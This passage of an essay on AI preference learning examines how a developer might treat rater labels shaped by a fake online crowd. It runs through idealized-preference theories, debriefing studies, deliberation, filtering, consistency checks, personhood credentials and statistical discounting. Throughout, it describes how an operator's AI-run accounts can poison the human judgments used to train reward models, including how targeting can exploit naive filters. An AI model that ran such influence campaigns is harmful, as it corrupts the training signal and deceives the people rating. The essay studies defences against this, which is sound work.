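Rosa would probably want to know that one operator ran the accounts that persuaded her. A developer could therefore try to replace her label with the reply she would have chosen if she had known this and thought the matter over, and train on that instead. That choice is an idealized preference, meaning what a person would prefer under specified better conditions, such as full information and clear reasoning. The proposal is attractive because the answer still depends on Rosa's own values. It works only if there is a fact about what she would choose and somebody can find it out.

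### Four ways to improve the person who chooses

Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) tests desires by what he calls cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they matter. Nobody argues with them or tells them what to value. A desire that survives this process counts as rational. The process changes what the person believes and attends to, but not how their desires respond to facts, so a desire too ingrained to fade also counts as rational. Rosa would picture one operator typing under ten names whenever she felt drawn to the closure, and if she still wanted it, her desire would pass Brandt's test.

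In an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), John Harsanyi contrasts the manifest preferences that people's behaviour reveals with their true preferences. True preferences are the ones people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. Harsanyi maintains that a person's own preferences are the final standard of what is good for them, but he excludes malicious preferences when adding up everyone's preferences.

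*Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) treats the improved person as an adviser. Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick, craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete knowledge of Lonnie and his surroundings and makes no errors in reasoning about means and ends. Lonnie-Plus says that, in Lonnie's place, he would want to want clear fluids. This can differ from what he wants for himself, since he may have no use for a drink or for further information. The adviser improves on Lonnie only in knowledge and reasoning, and he takes into account Lonnie's actual body, tastes and circumstances.

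Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applies the idea to a powerful AI system and to humanity as a whole. He starts with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so someone who wants to help Fred should give him box B. Yudkowsky's proposed system would go much further, working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had "grown up farther together". It would act only where the resulting wishes agree. The extrapolation would start from humanity as it is now, including people's own wishes about how to carry it out. Yudkowsky soon considered the document obsolete, but it remains the best-known version of the idea in AI alignment.

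Brandt, Harsanyi and Railton idealize one person at a time, whereas Yudkowsky's idealized people grow up together and go on influencing each other. This leaves room for social proof. Their eventual agreement might reflect a long and honest exchange of reasons, but it might also be partly conformity, and a conclusion that spread from a few deceived people could look like one that everybody had reached separately.

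### Why correct a preference at all

If something is good for Rosa because she wants it, it is not obvious why anyone should ask what she would want under better conditions. David Enoch makes this objection by comparing preferences to a watch, and *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes the comparison in order to answer it. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be correct and there would be no reason to improve the mechanism. Enoch concludes that people who idealize preferences either assume an independent truth about what is good or adjust the procedure until it gives the answers they like.

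Sobel answers that better information gives people an accurate idea of what they are choosing. To find out someone's favourite ice cream, a careful tester would have them rinse their mouth between flavours and would vary the order, in case toothpaste had spoiled the first one. The tester can do this without a prior view about which flavour is best.

This is a good defence of correcting Rosa's belief about the crowd. She had used the invented residents' enthusiasm to predict how a car-free street would feel, and she would judge the street more accurately without it. But the defence does not cover every change that the developer thinks would make her choose more sensibly. Making her more patient, or more concerned about traffic, would change Rosa herself.

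### Whether full information is possible

Brandt's test requires facts to be represented vividly. David Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) objects that different ways of representing the same fact can move a person differently. Rosa could read that one operator ran ten accounts, or she could watch a film of the operator laughing at the residents, which might anger her and turn her against the closure. Both would inform her, and "as vividly as possible" does not settle which one gives her rational preference.

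Knowing what a whole life would be like is harder still. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the full-information approach unworkable, partly because an adviser may have to experience a life to know what it is like. To compare several lives, the adviser could live them one after another, but the earlier lives would affect how the adviser experienced the later ones. Someone who had already lived in a large city could not discover what village life is like for a person who has known nothing else. Alternatively, the adviser could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. The adviser would then hold several conflicting judgments, each formed during a different life, and would need some way to choose between them.

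Connie Rosati raises two related objections, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review of her paper. First, people may not care what their adviser wants for them. Consider someone who bluntly points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them, but if she has none herself, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for her. Second, it takes a certain kind of person to appreciate a life of close attention to others, and a different kind to appreciate a life of obtuseness. An adviser who could appreciate both might have no settled personality on which to base a preference.

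Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is puzzling but not impossible, and that her arguments do not apply to a more modest standard, under which people know only as much as they are capable of knowing. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong forum post that critically summarizes Sobel's paper, questions the demand that the adviser never make a mistake, since an adviser that sometimes contradicted itself could still be useful, as human advisers are. A commenter there suggests that when equally well-informed versions of a person disagree, the two lives may not be comparable.

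The modest standard is enough for much of what a developer needs. Rosa can learn that the residents were invented without living every possible life. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, likewise drops the requirement that preferences be perfectly informed, and defends preferences that rest on accurate information about the options and are reasonably consistent. Velleman's objection still applies on a smaller scale, because somebody has to decide how to tell Rosa about the accounts.

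### Whether the order of corrections matters

Railton suggests that a long series of small corrections might lead from the actual person to the fully informed one. In a footnote, he concedes that this works only if the order of the corrections makes no difference in the end, which he calls a big "if".

The order in which someone learns evidence about a fact need not affect their conclusion. In the earlier calculation, Rosa started with even odds that the closure was good, and hearing from ten apparently independent residents multiplied those odds by about 58. Learning about the operator divides them by the same amount. Suppose she also sees a traffic report that would be twice as likely if the closure were bad, which halves the odds. They end up at 1 to 2 whether she hears about the operator or the traffic report first.

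Preferences can depend on when a correction comes, because it may change what a person does or notices next. Suppose the town is about to hold its first car-free weekend. If Rosa hears about the fake accounts beforehand, she may lose interest, stay at home and remain undecided. If she hears about them only after going, she may already have found that she likes the quiet.

A defender of full information could say that a properly informed Rosa would have experienced the weekend in both cases. But she may enjoy it more if she goes believing that everyone around her is delighted, and that enjoyment may last after she learns the truth. If she goes knowing that the enthusiasm was invented, she might have a dull afternoon. Both versions of Rosa would then have attended the weekend and learned the same facts, but would still disagree.

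A developer could choose to use an idealized preference only when every reasonable order of correction leads to it. This resembles Yudkowsky's rule of acting only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. The developer's rule would leave Rosa's label blank, which is honest but gives the reward model nothing to learn from.

### Setting aside unreliable choices

Economists face a version of this problem when people's choices vary with irrelevant details, such as the order of dishes in a cafeteria. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method that relies on choices and does not require a theory of the mind behind them. As Fumagalli describes it, including Bernheim's later refinements, it works like this:

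1. Note the ancillary conditions of each choice, which are features of the setting that may affect behaviour but have no bearing on the person's welfare.
2. Set aside choices that rest on a demonstrable mistake. The person must have understood the options in a way that conflicts with the information available to them, and must have been ready to choose something else without that error.
3. Treat one option as unambiguously better than another if, in the remaining choices, the person never picks the second when the first is available. If the choices conflict, leave open which option is better.

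The street feed looks like an ancillary condition. Some raters would choose B without it and A with it, so the method cannot rank A and B for them unless the developer can set aside one of the two choices. The natural one to set aside is the choice made after seeing the feed, but it does not quite fit the definition of a mistake. Nothing available to Rosa showed that the accounts were fake, so her view of the options was consistent with her information. The developer could instead judge mistakes by what the developer knows. That seems sensible here, but raters hold many other false beliefs, and the developer would have to decide which of those to correct.

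The method can still be useful without a verdict on every rater. Suppose a comparison group shows that the feed raises support for A from 40% to 50% and pushes nobody towards B. Then 40% of raters choose A either way, 50% choose B either way, and the remaining 10% choose A only if they see the feed. Support for A is between 40% and 50%, so A cannot have a majority, however the developer counts that 10%. If support had started at 46% and risen by the same amount, the range would be 46% to 56%, and the method could not determine a winner. Bernheim grants that his approach may not discriminate well where inconsistent choices are widespread.

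### The missing inner agent

Economists often treat people's inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen without those errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this practice preference purification and criticise it. They argue that it implicitly assumes a rational agent with stable preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants, and they see no general reason to believe such an agent exists.

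A cafeteria customer takes cake when it is at the front of the display and fruit when the fruit is there. Better reasoning will not necessarily tell him which he really prefers, because he may have made no error in either case. His appetite may simply respond to what he sees first. Removing the effect of the display may leave him with no preference between the two.

Fumagalli replies that economists can require preferences to be informed and consistent without supposing that an inner agent already holds such preferences. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a related defence based on structural rationality, which concerns how a person's attitudes fit together rather than the mental process that produced them. These replies convincingly answer the charge that purification must assume an inner agent, but they do not show that only one preference would meet the requirements.

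The Rosa who came to enjoy car-free weekends because of the fake crowd now knows what they are like and consistently prefers them. A Rosa who had never seen the feed would be equally informed and consistent, but bored by car-free weekends. Neither is making a mistake, so we can't choose between their preferences by asking which is better informed or more consistent.

Instead of correcting Rosa's present beliefs, the developer might ask what she would prefer if she had never seen the fake crowd. The developer would again have to choose what replaces the crowd in her past, because there is no version of Rosa without a social history who could say what she really likes.

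Brandt's list of suspect desires offers a partial solution. It includes "artificial" desires, which people pick up from others and which experience of the thing itself could not have produced. For example, a child might learn from its parents' remarks to despise an occupation it has never seen. By this standard, wanting an untried closure only because a crowd praised it is suspect. Rosa's pleasure in the weekends is not suspect, because her own experience supports it. This seems about right, even though it lets the operator succeed in changing somebody's taste.

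### Telling people that the crowd was fake

Most raters in the street example have only a prediction about the closure, so correcting a false belief could change their choice. The simplest way to find out whether it would is to tell them about the operator and ask again. Psychologists who deceive participants have long been expected to do something similar by explaining the deception at the end of the experiment.

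Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception*, asked people to distinguish real suicide notes from invented ones. They told some participants they had done very well and others they had done badly, regardless of their answers. Even after learning that the scores were random, participants given high scores rated their own ability at the task higher than participants given low scores rated theirs. A fuller debriefing, which also explained how first impressions can outlast the evidence for them, generally removed the effect on people's views of themselves.

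One explanation is that people come up with reasons for a belief and keep those reasons after the original evidence is discredited. In a study by Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), participants read case histories that linked risk-taking to success or failure as a firefighter. After learning that the cases were invented, participants still tended to believe in the link, especially if they had written an explanation of it. Rosa may have told friends why a closure would help the shops. Those arguments do not rely on the crowd, so she may keep them after it is gone.

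False information can keep affecting people's attitudes after they stop believing it. Thorson (2016), in *Belief Echoes*, gave participants false negative information about a political candidate and immediately corrected it. Participants accepted the correction but still rated the candidate lower than people who had never seen the claim. This is the more worrying result for preference data, because a rater's label records an attitude. Rosa could correctly answer that the residents were fake and still feel warmer towards reply A.

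The effect that remains after a correction is often small. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections did not entirely remove the influence of misinformation, but the average remaining effect was a correlation of only 0.05, barely distinguishable from zero. Corrections worked less well when people had seen the false claim repeatedly or when the correction came late, and both would be true of a feed that ran for months. Longer corrections may help. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss their evidence with an AI model. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average and showed no sign of rising again two months later. Most of the belief remained, but these people had presumably held it for longer than Rosa has held hers.

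Labeling the posts would be easier than debriefing people. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Almost 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far their views moved.

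This result may be only weak evidence about synthetic consensus, though it seems to count against disclosure. Each participant read an argument, and learning who wrote an argument doesn't make it better or worse, so ignoring the label could have been reasonable. By contrast, ten voices carry weight because they belong to ten people. A useful label would therefore have to disclose that one operator ran all the accounts. The label "AI-generated" doesn't disclose this, since ten real residents could each have used a chatbot to write a post.

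Telling raters that the praise was fake could also push them too far the other way. Wegener and Petty (1995) found that people correct their judgments according to their own theories of how they have been biased, and can overcorrect when those theories are wrong. A rater might choose reply B out of resentment, or might comply again, this time by giving the answer the developer seems to want.

An experiment could measure how well a debriefing works by randomly assigning raters to three groups: those who never see the feed, those who see it, and those who see it and then learn the truth. If the feed raises support for A from 40% to 50% and the debriefing removes three quarters of the rise, support in the third group would be 42.5%. Detecting the remaining 2.5-point rise with 80% probability would take about 6,100 raters in each group. A rise of that size would matter only for closely divided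 questions. It would also be ambiguous, because some of the raters responsible for it would have reconsidered and found their own reasons to support A, while others would still be influenced by the feed. Brandt would accept both kinds of preference, since both persisted after the raters learned the truth.

Debriefing everyone who rates a model would be expensive, so a developer might have an AI model predict how raters would choose if they knew the truth. The predictions could be only as good as the debriefed answers the model learned from. Harsanyi cautioned that reliable information about other people's true preferences is even scarcer than information about their manifest ones.

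### Deliberation as an approximation

Organisers can try to inform some people and see what they think, rather than predict what informed people would think. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small moderated groups and questions competing experts. Participants then answer the same questionnaire in private, and they do not have to reach agreement.

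In 2019, a deliberative poll called America in One Room brought more than 500 registered voters together for a long weekend. Democrats and Republicans moved closer on many divisive proposals. For example, Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live and work legally in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin and colleagues report that the participants' voting still differed from a control group's about a year later.

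Large changes show that people's first answers were not final, but do not prove that their second answers are closer to an ideal. Participants may have learned the facts, come to like the people at their table or picked up on what the organisers seemed to want. The control group stayed at home, so comparing participants with it cannot separate these effects.

Discussion can make conformity worse. In 2005, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together about 60 people from two Colorado cities, one liberal and one conservative, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in like-minded groups. Most groups became more extreme, and their members' opinions became more alike, even in private answers afterwards.

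Deliberative polls seem to avoid most of this. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) examined 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 polls. They found that groups did not strongly or routinely become more uniform, move to an extreme or adopt the views of their more advantaged members, though there was a faint tendency towards uniformity. Mixed groups, moderators, balanced material and private final answers probably all help. The private answers recall Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, in which students conformed less if they had first written down their own answer.

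A fake crowd could still affect deliberation through the opinions people bring to it. If half of the raters were exposed and support for the closure rose ten points among them, support across the pool would rise from 40% to 45%. In randomly drawn groups of nine, the share starting with a majority for the closure would rise from 27% to 38%. Where groups drift towards their initial majority, discussion would then increase the operator's influence. An organiser could reduce the risk by telling every group about the fake accounts before it starts talking.

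AI can make deliberation easier. *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts many group statements, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings to hold a simulated election and shows the group the winning statement. Members write criticisms, the system revises the statement, and the members vote.

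The research involved 5,734 participants. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, though these mediators were fellow participants, not professionals. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public produced similar results.

Members do not meet face to face, which should reduce the pressure to please one another. But the system shows them a statement of what their group has in common, which is a form of social proof. Some of the eight points could come from people moving towards an apparent consensus rather than towards better reasons. Researchers could test this by giving some groups a statement drawn from another group's opinions. If members moved towards it just as much, the appearance of agreement would explain much of the shift.

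The system also does not check facts. If half of a group believed that most of the town wanted the street closed, the system would treat that belief as part of their opinions and look for a statement the whole group could accept. It could summarize the group's views fairly without anyone learning that the residents in the feed did not exist.

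## Filtering: leaving influenced preferences out

A developer who cannot work out what Rosa would have preferred under better conditions could leave her label out of the training data. This avoids guessing her preference, but the developer still has to decide what to remove. The developer could remove certain raters, such as everyone who saw the street feed, or certain items, such as every comparison about street closures, no matter who judged it. The developer could also drop all labels from the months when the feed was running, or leave out a particular kind of preference, such as any that rests on what other people seem to want.

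Removing exposed raters works in the street example because the remaining raters choose A 40% of the time, as the whole group would have without the feed. But this depends on chance having determined who saw the feed and on the developer knowing who did, and both conditions are unusual. Removing the items would not stop the model from giving advice on street closures, because the reward model would still score that advice based on what it learned from other comparisons. Removing all labels from the period would also discard those of residents who changed their minds after reading an honest traffic survey.

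### Kinds of preference that philosophers leave out

Theories that judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences have trouble with preferences such as a sadist's. Robert Goodin's *Laundering preferences*, an essay first published in 1986, proposes input filters, which exclude certain preferences from consideration. He contrasts these with output filters such as legal rights, which rule out some results however many people want them. Goodin tries to justify input filters by appealing to people's own preferences, so that nobody has to impose an outside standard.

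Several of his reasons seem to apply to Rosa. People sometimes choose on incomplete information, so their choices misrepresent what they want. They also have preferences about their preferences, and Rosa would probably rather not let invented neighbours sway her. Finally, people may agree to give up some preferences if others do the same. Raters could accept a rule that sets aside labels influenced by fake accounts, including their own, because it would protect them from other raters' influenced labels. A developer could ask them about such a rule before they start work. Incomplete information is a weaker reason for filtering, though, because it supports finding out what Rosa really wants more than ignoring her.

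John Harsanyi's reason for excluding sadism, envy, resentment and malice is narrower. He bases morality on general goodwill, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else out of spite. Rosa wants a quieter street and wishes nobody harm, so this gives no reason to exclude her preference. If the feed had taught residents to despise drivers, Harsanyi would exclude the resulting malice, but he would also exclude malice they had learned from real neighbours.

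Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader exclusion in a 1976 essay on law school admissions in The New York Review of Books. He would leave out external preferences, which concern what others should get, and count only personal preferences, which concern what people will enjoy themselves. Suppose a town can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre, and some people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. Counting their preferences gives the swimmers extra support, which Dworkin calls double counting. A person's chance of getting what they want then depends partly on whether others approve of them. Dworkin's main concern was racial segregation, where contempt for black applicants could make excluding them look like a benefit to the community.

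Dworkin's argument covers only some influenced preferences. Suppose a resident who never uses the main street chooses reply A out of goodwill, because so many neighbours seem to want the closure. She has an external preference on behalf of people who do not exist, so counting it effectively gives the invented residents a vote. But Rosa took the crowd mainly as a sign that she would enjoy a car-free street herself, so her preference is personal and Dworkin's rule would keep it.

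The rule would also remove preferences that most people would want included. Michael Winger, a lawyer, objected in a letter about the essay that arguments for welfare programmes and charity depend on external preferences. In the street example, the developer would have to discard the label of someone who chooses B so that a neighbour can still drive to the clinic.

Chang reviews this debate in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000). H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving out external preferences undercounts the people who hold them by denying them equal concern. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting assumes what it needs to prove, but still excludes external preferences because many of them conflict with giving everyone equal concern. But Chang would keep personal preferences that grew out of external ones. Some people enjoy recycling because of their moral convictions, and a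 planner who ignored that enjoyment would have a reason to make them recycle less. By similar reasoning, Rosa's enjoyment of car-free weekends should count even if a fake crowd first persuaded her to go.

The two kinds of preference can also be hard to separate. DeBell (2006), in *Affirmative Action in Higher Education*, describes a football fan who wants to watch a game in a large, enthusiastic crowd. The fan's wish that others attend is external, but the crowd is also part of what the fan enjoys. A car-free street is similar, because most people would find it dull if nobody else came. Dworkin accepts that sometimes no practical test can separate the personal and external parts of a preference, and a label for reply A contains no information about either part.

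### Removing inconsistent raters

A developer cannot see a rater's motives but can check whether the rater gives the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues propose using such checks to sort responses into four types:

| Type of response | What is behind it | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view put together from whatever is salient | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
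| Measurement artifact | A failure of the rating process, such as misreading | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, which may still be weakly formed | Train on it |

A developer can test a rater's consistency by repeating an item on another occasion, rewording it, changing the order of the options, or comparing the rater's answers to different items that involve the same value. An answer that changes over time suggests a non-attitude, and sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference.

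Ghafouri and colleagues applied the tests of time and wording to two public datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for AI replies, and PluriHarms contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are, from 0 to 100. The researchers looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

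In 44 of the inconsistent cases in PRISM, a person gave different scores to exactly the same prompt and reply. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 points on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These proportions do not show how common non-attitudes are in preference data generally, because the researchers classified only cases they already knew to be inconsistent.

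In PluriHarms, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points when two prompts meant the same thing but were worded differently. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues left out the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Raters' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of their inconsistency, so developers could not easily screen for it in advance.

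The 18.6% figure shows that a filter can greatly change what a model learns, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models. When only a few people rate each prompt, some majorities would flip even if a developer removed the same number of raters at random. The scale could also explain part of the link between consistency and strictness, because someone who rates most prompts close to 100 has little room to vary. A person who gave every prompt 100 without reading it would get perfect scores on the time and wording tests.

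### Preferences that are stable because of the feed

Consistency tests measure whether a preference is stable, and synthetic consensus can make preferences more stable. Suppose that, of every 100 raters who have not seen the street feed, 30 always choose A, 50 always choose B, and 20 are undecided and choose at random each time. On average, 40% of the 100 choose A. If the feed gives the 20 undecided raters a firm preference for A, 50% of exposed raters choose it, which matches the ten-point shift used as a working assumption.

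With 100 raters in each group, A gets 45% of the labels. The developer then asks everyone twice and removes those who change their answer. About ten of the raters who never saw the feed fail this test, and every exposed rater passes. A's share among the remaining 190 raters is 44.7%, almost unchanged.

The other tests have the same weakness. A rater firmly convinced by the feed will probably choose A regardless of the wording or the order of the replies. A broader campaign for car-free streets could also make a rater's answers to different questions more consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their method. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can apply that reading consistently and pass, even if the developer meant something else.

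Asking raters the same question again after the feed had stopped would catch some temporary changes of mind, but it would also filter out raters who had thought the matter over or learned something new, while keeping those who ignore new evidence. A strict consistency filter may therefore favour dogmatic raters on the contested questions where open-minded ones are most useful.

### Blind rating and proof of personhood

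Blind rating hides other people's votes and any suggested answer, so social proof does not reach raters while they work. It should help, since fake upvotes strongly affected later votes and suggested tags strongly affected annotators. But it cannot remove an influence that reached raters beforehand. It also cannot help a developer who trains on existing votes from a public forum, because the voters have already seen the totals.

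Another approach is to check that each rater is a real person. According to *Personhood Credentials* (2025), proof of personhood emerged to stop one operator from posing as many users of a network, a problem that particularly affects blockchain systems. It verifies that each participant is human and unique. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe a version that also protects privacy:

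1. A trusted issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person, for example by meeting them or examining a physical document. It gives each person at most one credential.
2. The person uses the credential to sign up to a website. A cryptographic proof shows that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one.
3. The website can then limit each credential to one account. Neither the issuer nor other websites can trace what the person does there.

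In 2024, AI systems could not pass as people offline or break advanced cryptography, and the design relied on both limits. Developers would need to keep checking that both still hold as models improve.

On a rating site, such credentials would make it hard for an operator to enter thousands of fabricated labels, but they would not remove influenced preferences like Rosa's. She is a real person with one credential and one account, so she would pass the check every time.

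Credentials could help more on the social network where Rosa saw the feed. If each account there required a separate credential, one operator could not easily pose as ten residents. That would prevent the influence instead of filtering it out later, but an AI developer usually cannot impose such a rule on someone else's platform. The operator could also pay real people to lend their accounts or post what an AI model wrote. Adler and colleagues warn that access to services using the credentials must be equitable. If it is not, a developer who required credentials would lose the judgments of people who could not easily get one.

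### Tracing exposure to fake accounts

If a platform identified the fake accounts, it could in principle work out who had seen their posts, and the developer could remove those raters' labels. But detection is unreliable. Adler and colleagues list anomaly detection and AI-content detection among the methods that often fail against highly capable AI. The developer would also need the platform's viewing records and a way to match them to raters, which many raters would have good reason to refuse.

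Even fairly successful detection would correct only part of the shift. Suppose 500 of 1,000 raters saw the feed, and the developer identifies and removes 300 of those 500. The 500 unexposed raters choose A 40% of the time, and the 200 exposed raters who remain choose it 50% of the time. A's share falls from 45% to 42.9%, less than halfway back to 40%, even though the developer found 60% of the exposed raters. The calculation also ignores raters whose friends passed on the feed's claims.

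### Data from before generative AI

A developer could avoid having to detect influenced preferences by using only judgments that people made before generative AI was widely available. These judgments could not reflect AI-run swarms or advice from chatbots, though they might reflect older influence operations and the ordinary tendency to follow earlier votes. But old data contains no judgments about newer proposals, such as a recent road scheme, and it leaves out whatever people have learned since.

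Collecting new judgments from people would keep the data current, but Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that such data may no longer be independent of AI. Their concern is that AI influences people's behaviour before anyone records it as human data. They distinguish this from model collapse, in which models lose information by training on text that other models wrote. Keeping old data, removing synthetic text and paying people for new answers can keep a dataset clean but "cannot restore the independence of the behaviour that produces it".

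The argument is convincing for new data, since verified people who rate alone may still have asked the same chatbot or read the same feed. It is less convincing for old data, which records what people wanted before these systems could influence them, although the age of that data is a problem.

How much independence people have lost is also uncertain. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say there is not yet enough evidence to tell how often people base important decisions on AI advice without checking it much. Reliance on AI varies with age, education, profession and culture, so a developer could still look for people who rarely use it. But those people, like residents who never saw the feed, might differ from everyone else in other ways.

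### Who gets filtered out

Real operators choose their audience, so a filter that removes exposed raters removes more people from some groups than from others. Suppose half of the raters live on the south side of town, whose only bus uses the main street, and half live on the north side. Without the feed, 20% of the south side and 60% of the north side would choose A, or 40% overall. The operator aims the feed at the south side, where most of the opposition is, and reaches 80% of raters there and 20% on the north side. The feed again raises support for A by ten percentage points among those who see it.

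If the developer keeps every label, A gets 45% and B still wins. If the developer removes all the exposed raters, four fifths of the rest live on the north side, and A wins with 52%. Filtering moves the result further from 40% than the feed did, in the direction the operator wanted.

If the feed changed nobody's mind but the developer still removed everyone who had seen it, A would get the same 52%. An operator who knew about the filter could get a group excluded just by showing its members fake posts. Removing these raters would be unfair even if it did not change the result, because the south side would lose most of its say for having been the target of a deception. The loss is particularly serious where raters are supposed to exercise authority, because a misleading feed does not take that authority away.

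The usual reply is that reweighting can restore representation. After filtering, the developer can give each remaining south-side rater four times the weight of each north-side rater. Both halves of the town have equal influence again, and A's share returns to 40%. But reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. If 500 of the original 1,000 raters remain, the estimate is about as precise as one from 320 equally weighted raters. That may be acceptable if the developer can afford to recruit more people.

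Reweighting works only if the unexposed people in a group have the same preferences as the exposed people would have had without the feed. Suppose 40% of the unexposed south-side raters favour the closure, but only 15% of the exposed ones would have favoured it without the feed. Overall south-side support without the feed would still have been 20%, but reweighting would put A at 50%, further from the truth than the 45% the developer would get by keeping every label. If the feed had reached everybody on the south side, there would be no unexposed raters there to reweight.

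## Discounting: keeping influenced preferences at reduced weight

If the feed moves opinion by ten points, nine in ten of the raters who saw it choose the reply they would have chosen without it. A developer who deletes all of those raters' labels therefore loses mostly good data. The developer can instead keep every label, estimate how far the feed moved people, and subtract that amount from the total. This avoids having to decide whether Rosa's vote for A depends on the feed.

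### Adding exposure to the Bradley-Terry model

The usual model makes the log-odds of choosing A over B equal to the difference between their scores. The corrected version has one more term:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + βz)

Here z is 1 for a rater who saw the feed and 0 for one who did not, and β is the amount the feed adds to the log-odds. In the original example, 40% of unexposed raters chose A, so the score gap is −0.41. Among exposed raters, 64% chose A, so β, the difference between the two groups' log-odds, is about 1.0. Setting z to 0 for everyone gives an estimated 40% for A, compared with the 52% of all raters who chose it.

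When there are many different comparisons, the term β also needs a sign. The developer adds β when only the first reply takes the campaign's side, subtracts it when only the second does, and leaves it out when both or neither do.

Developers already make similar corrections for other influences. On the public website Chatbot Arena, people vote between replies from two models, and longer replies tend to win. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, added terms for a reply's length, headers, bold text and lists to estimate each model's strength with these held constant. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended this to tone and emoji, after which Grok-3 fell in the rankings and Claude 3.7 rose. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* gives a general formula that allows further terms, which could include a rater's exposure to manufactured social proof. But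 exposure is harder to measure than length, because the reply doesn't show what the rater has been reading.

With a single pair of replies, the extra term does no better than deleting the exposed raters' labels, because those labels all go into estimating β and the score gap depends only on the unexposed raters. The term helps when many comparisons share the same β. If the feed shifted choices on a hundred pairs about street closures by the same amount, the developer could estimate that amount from all of them, subtract it, and still use the exposed raters' labels to learn about each pair. If the feed affected some pairs more than others, a single β would correct some too little and others too much.

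### Two ways the correction fails

If nobody recorded who saw the feed, a result of 52% for A is equally consistent with a town that no campaign reached and one where a feed raised support for A among half of the raters from 40% to 64%, or from 47% to 57%.

The developer could still estimate a range by guessing how many raters saw the feed and how far it moved them, though the range would be only as reliable as those guesses. If about half of the raters saw the feed and it moved them by at most ten points toward A, A's share without it was between 47% and 52%, so either reply might have won. If A's observed share were 45%, the range would be 40% to 45%, and B would be ahead anywhere in that range.

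Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyse a related problem by treating the prompt and the two replies like a treatment in a medical trial and the rater's choice as the outcome. Observed choices then show what people would choose in other cases only under certain conditions, including that no unrecorded factor affects both which texts a person judges and how they judge them. This can easily fail when users write their own prompts. In the paper's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do.

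Residents who have seen the street feed may similarly be more likely to ask a chatbot about the street. Assigning prompts to raters at random would solve that problem, but the feed would still influence the raters' preferences, so the developer would be accurately measuring influenced opinion.

Recording exposure is not enough either if people chose what to see. In each row of this table, half of the raters saw the feed, which raised their support for A by ten percentage points. Without the feed, 40% of all raters would have chosen A, so the pooled share is always 45%.

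| Who saw the feed | Exposed raters choosing A | Unexposed raters choosing A | Corrected share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random half | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Mostly people who already liked A | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Mostly people who disliked A | 40% | 50% | 50% |

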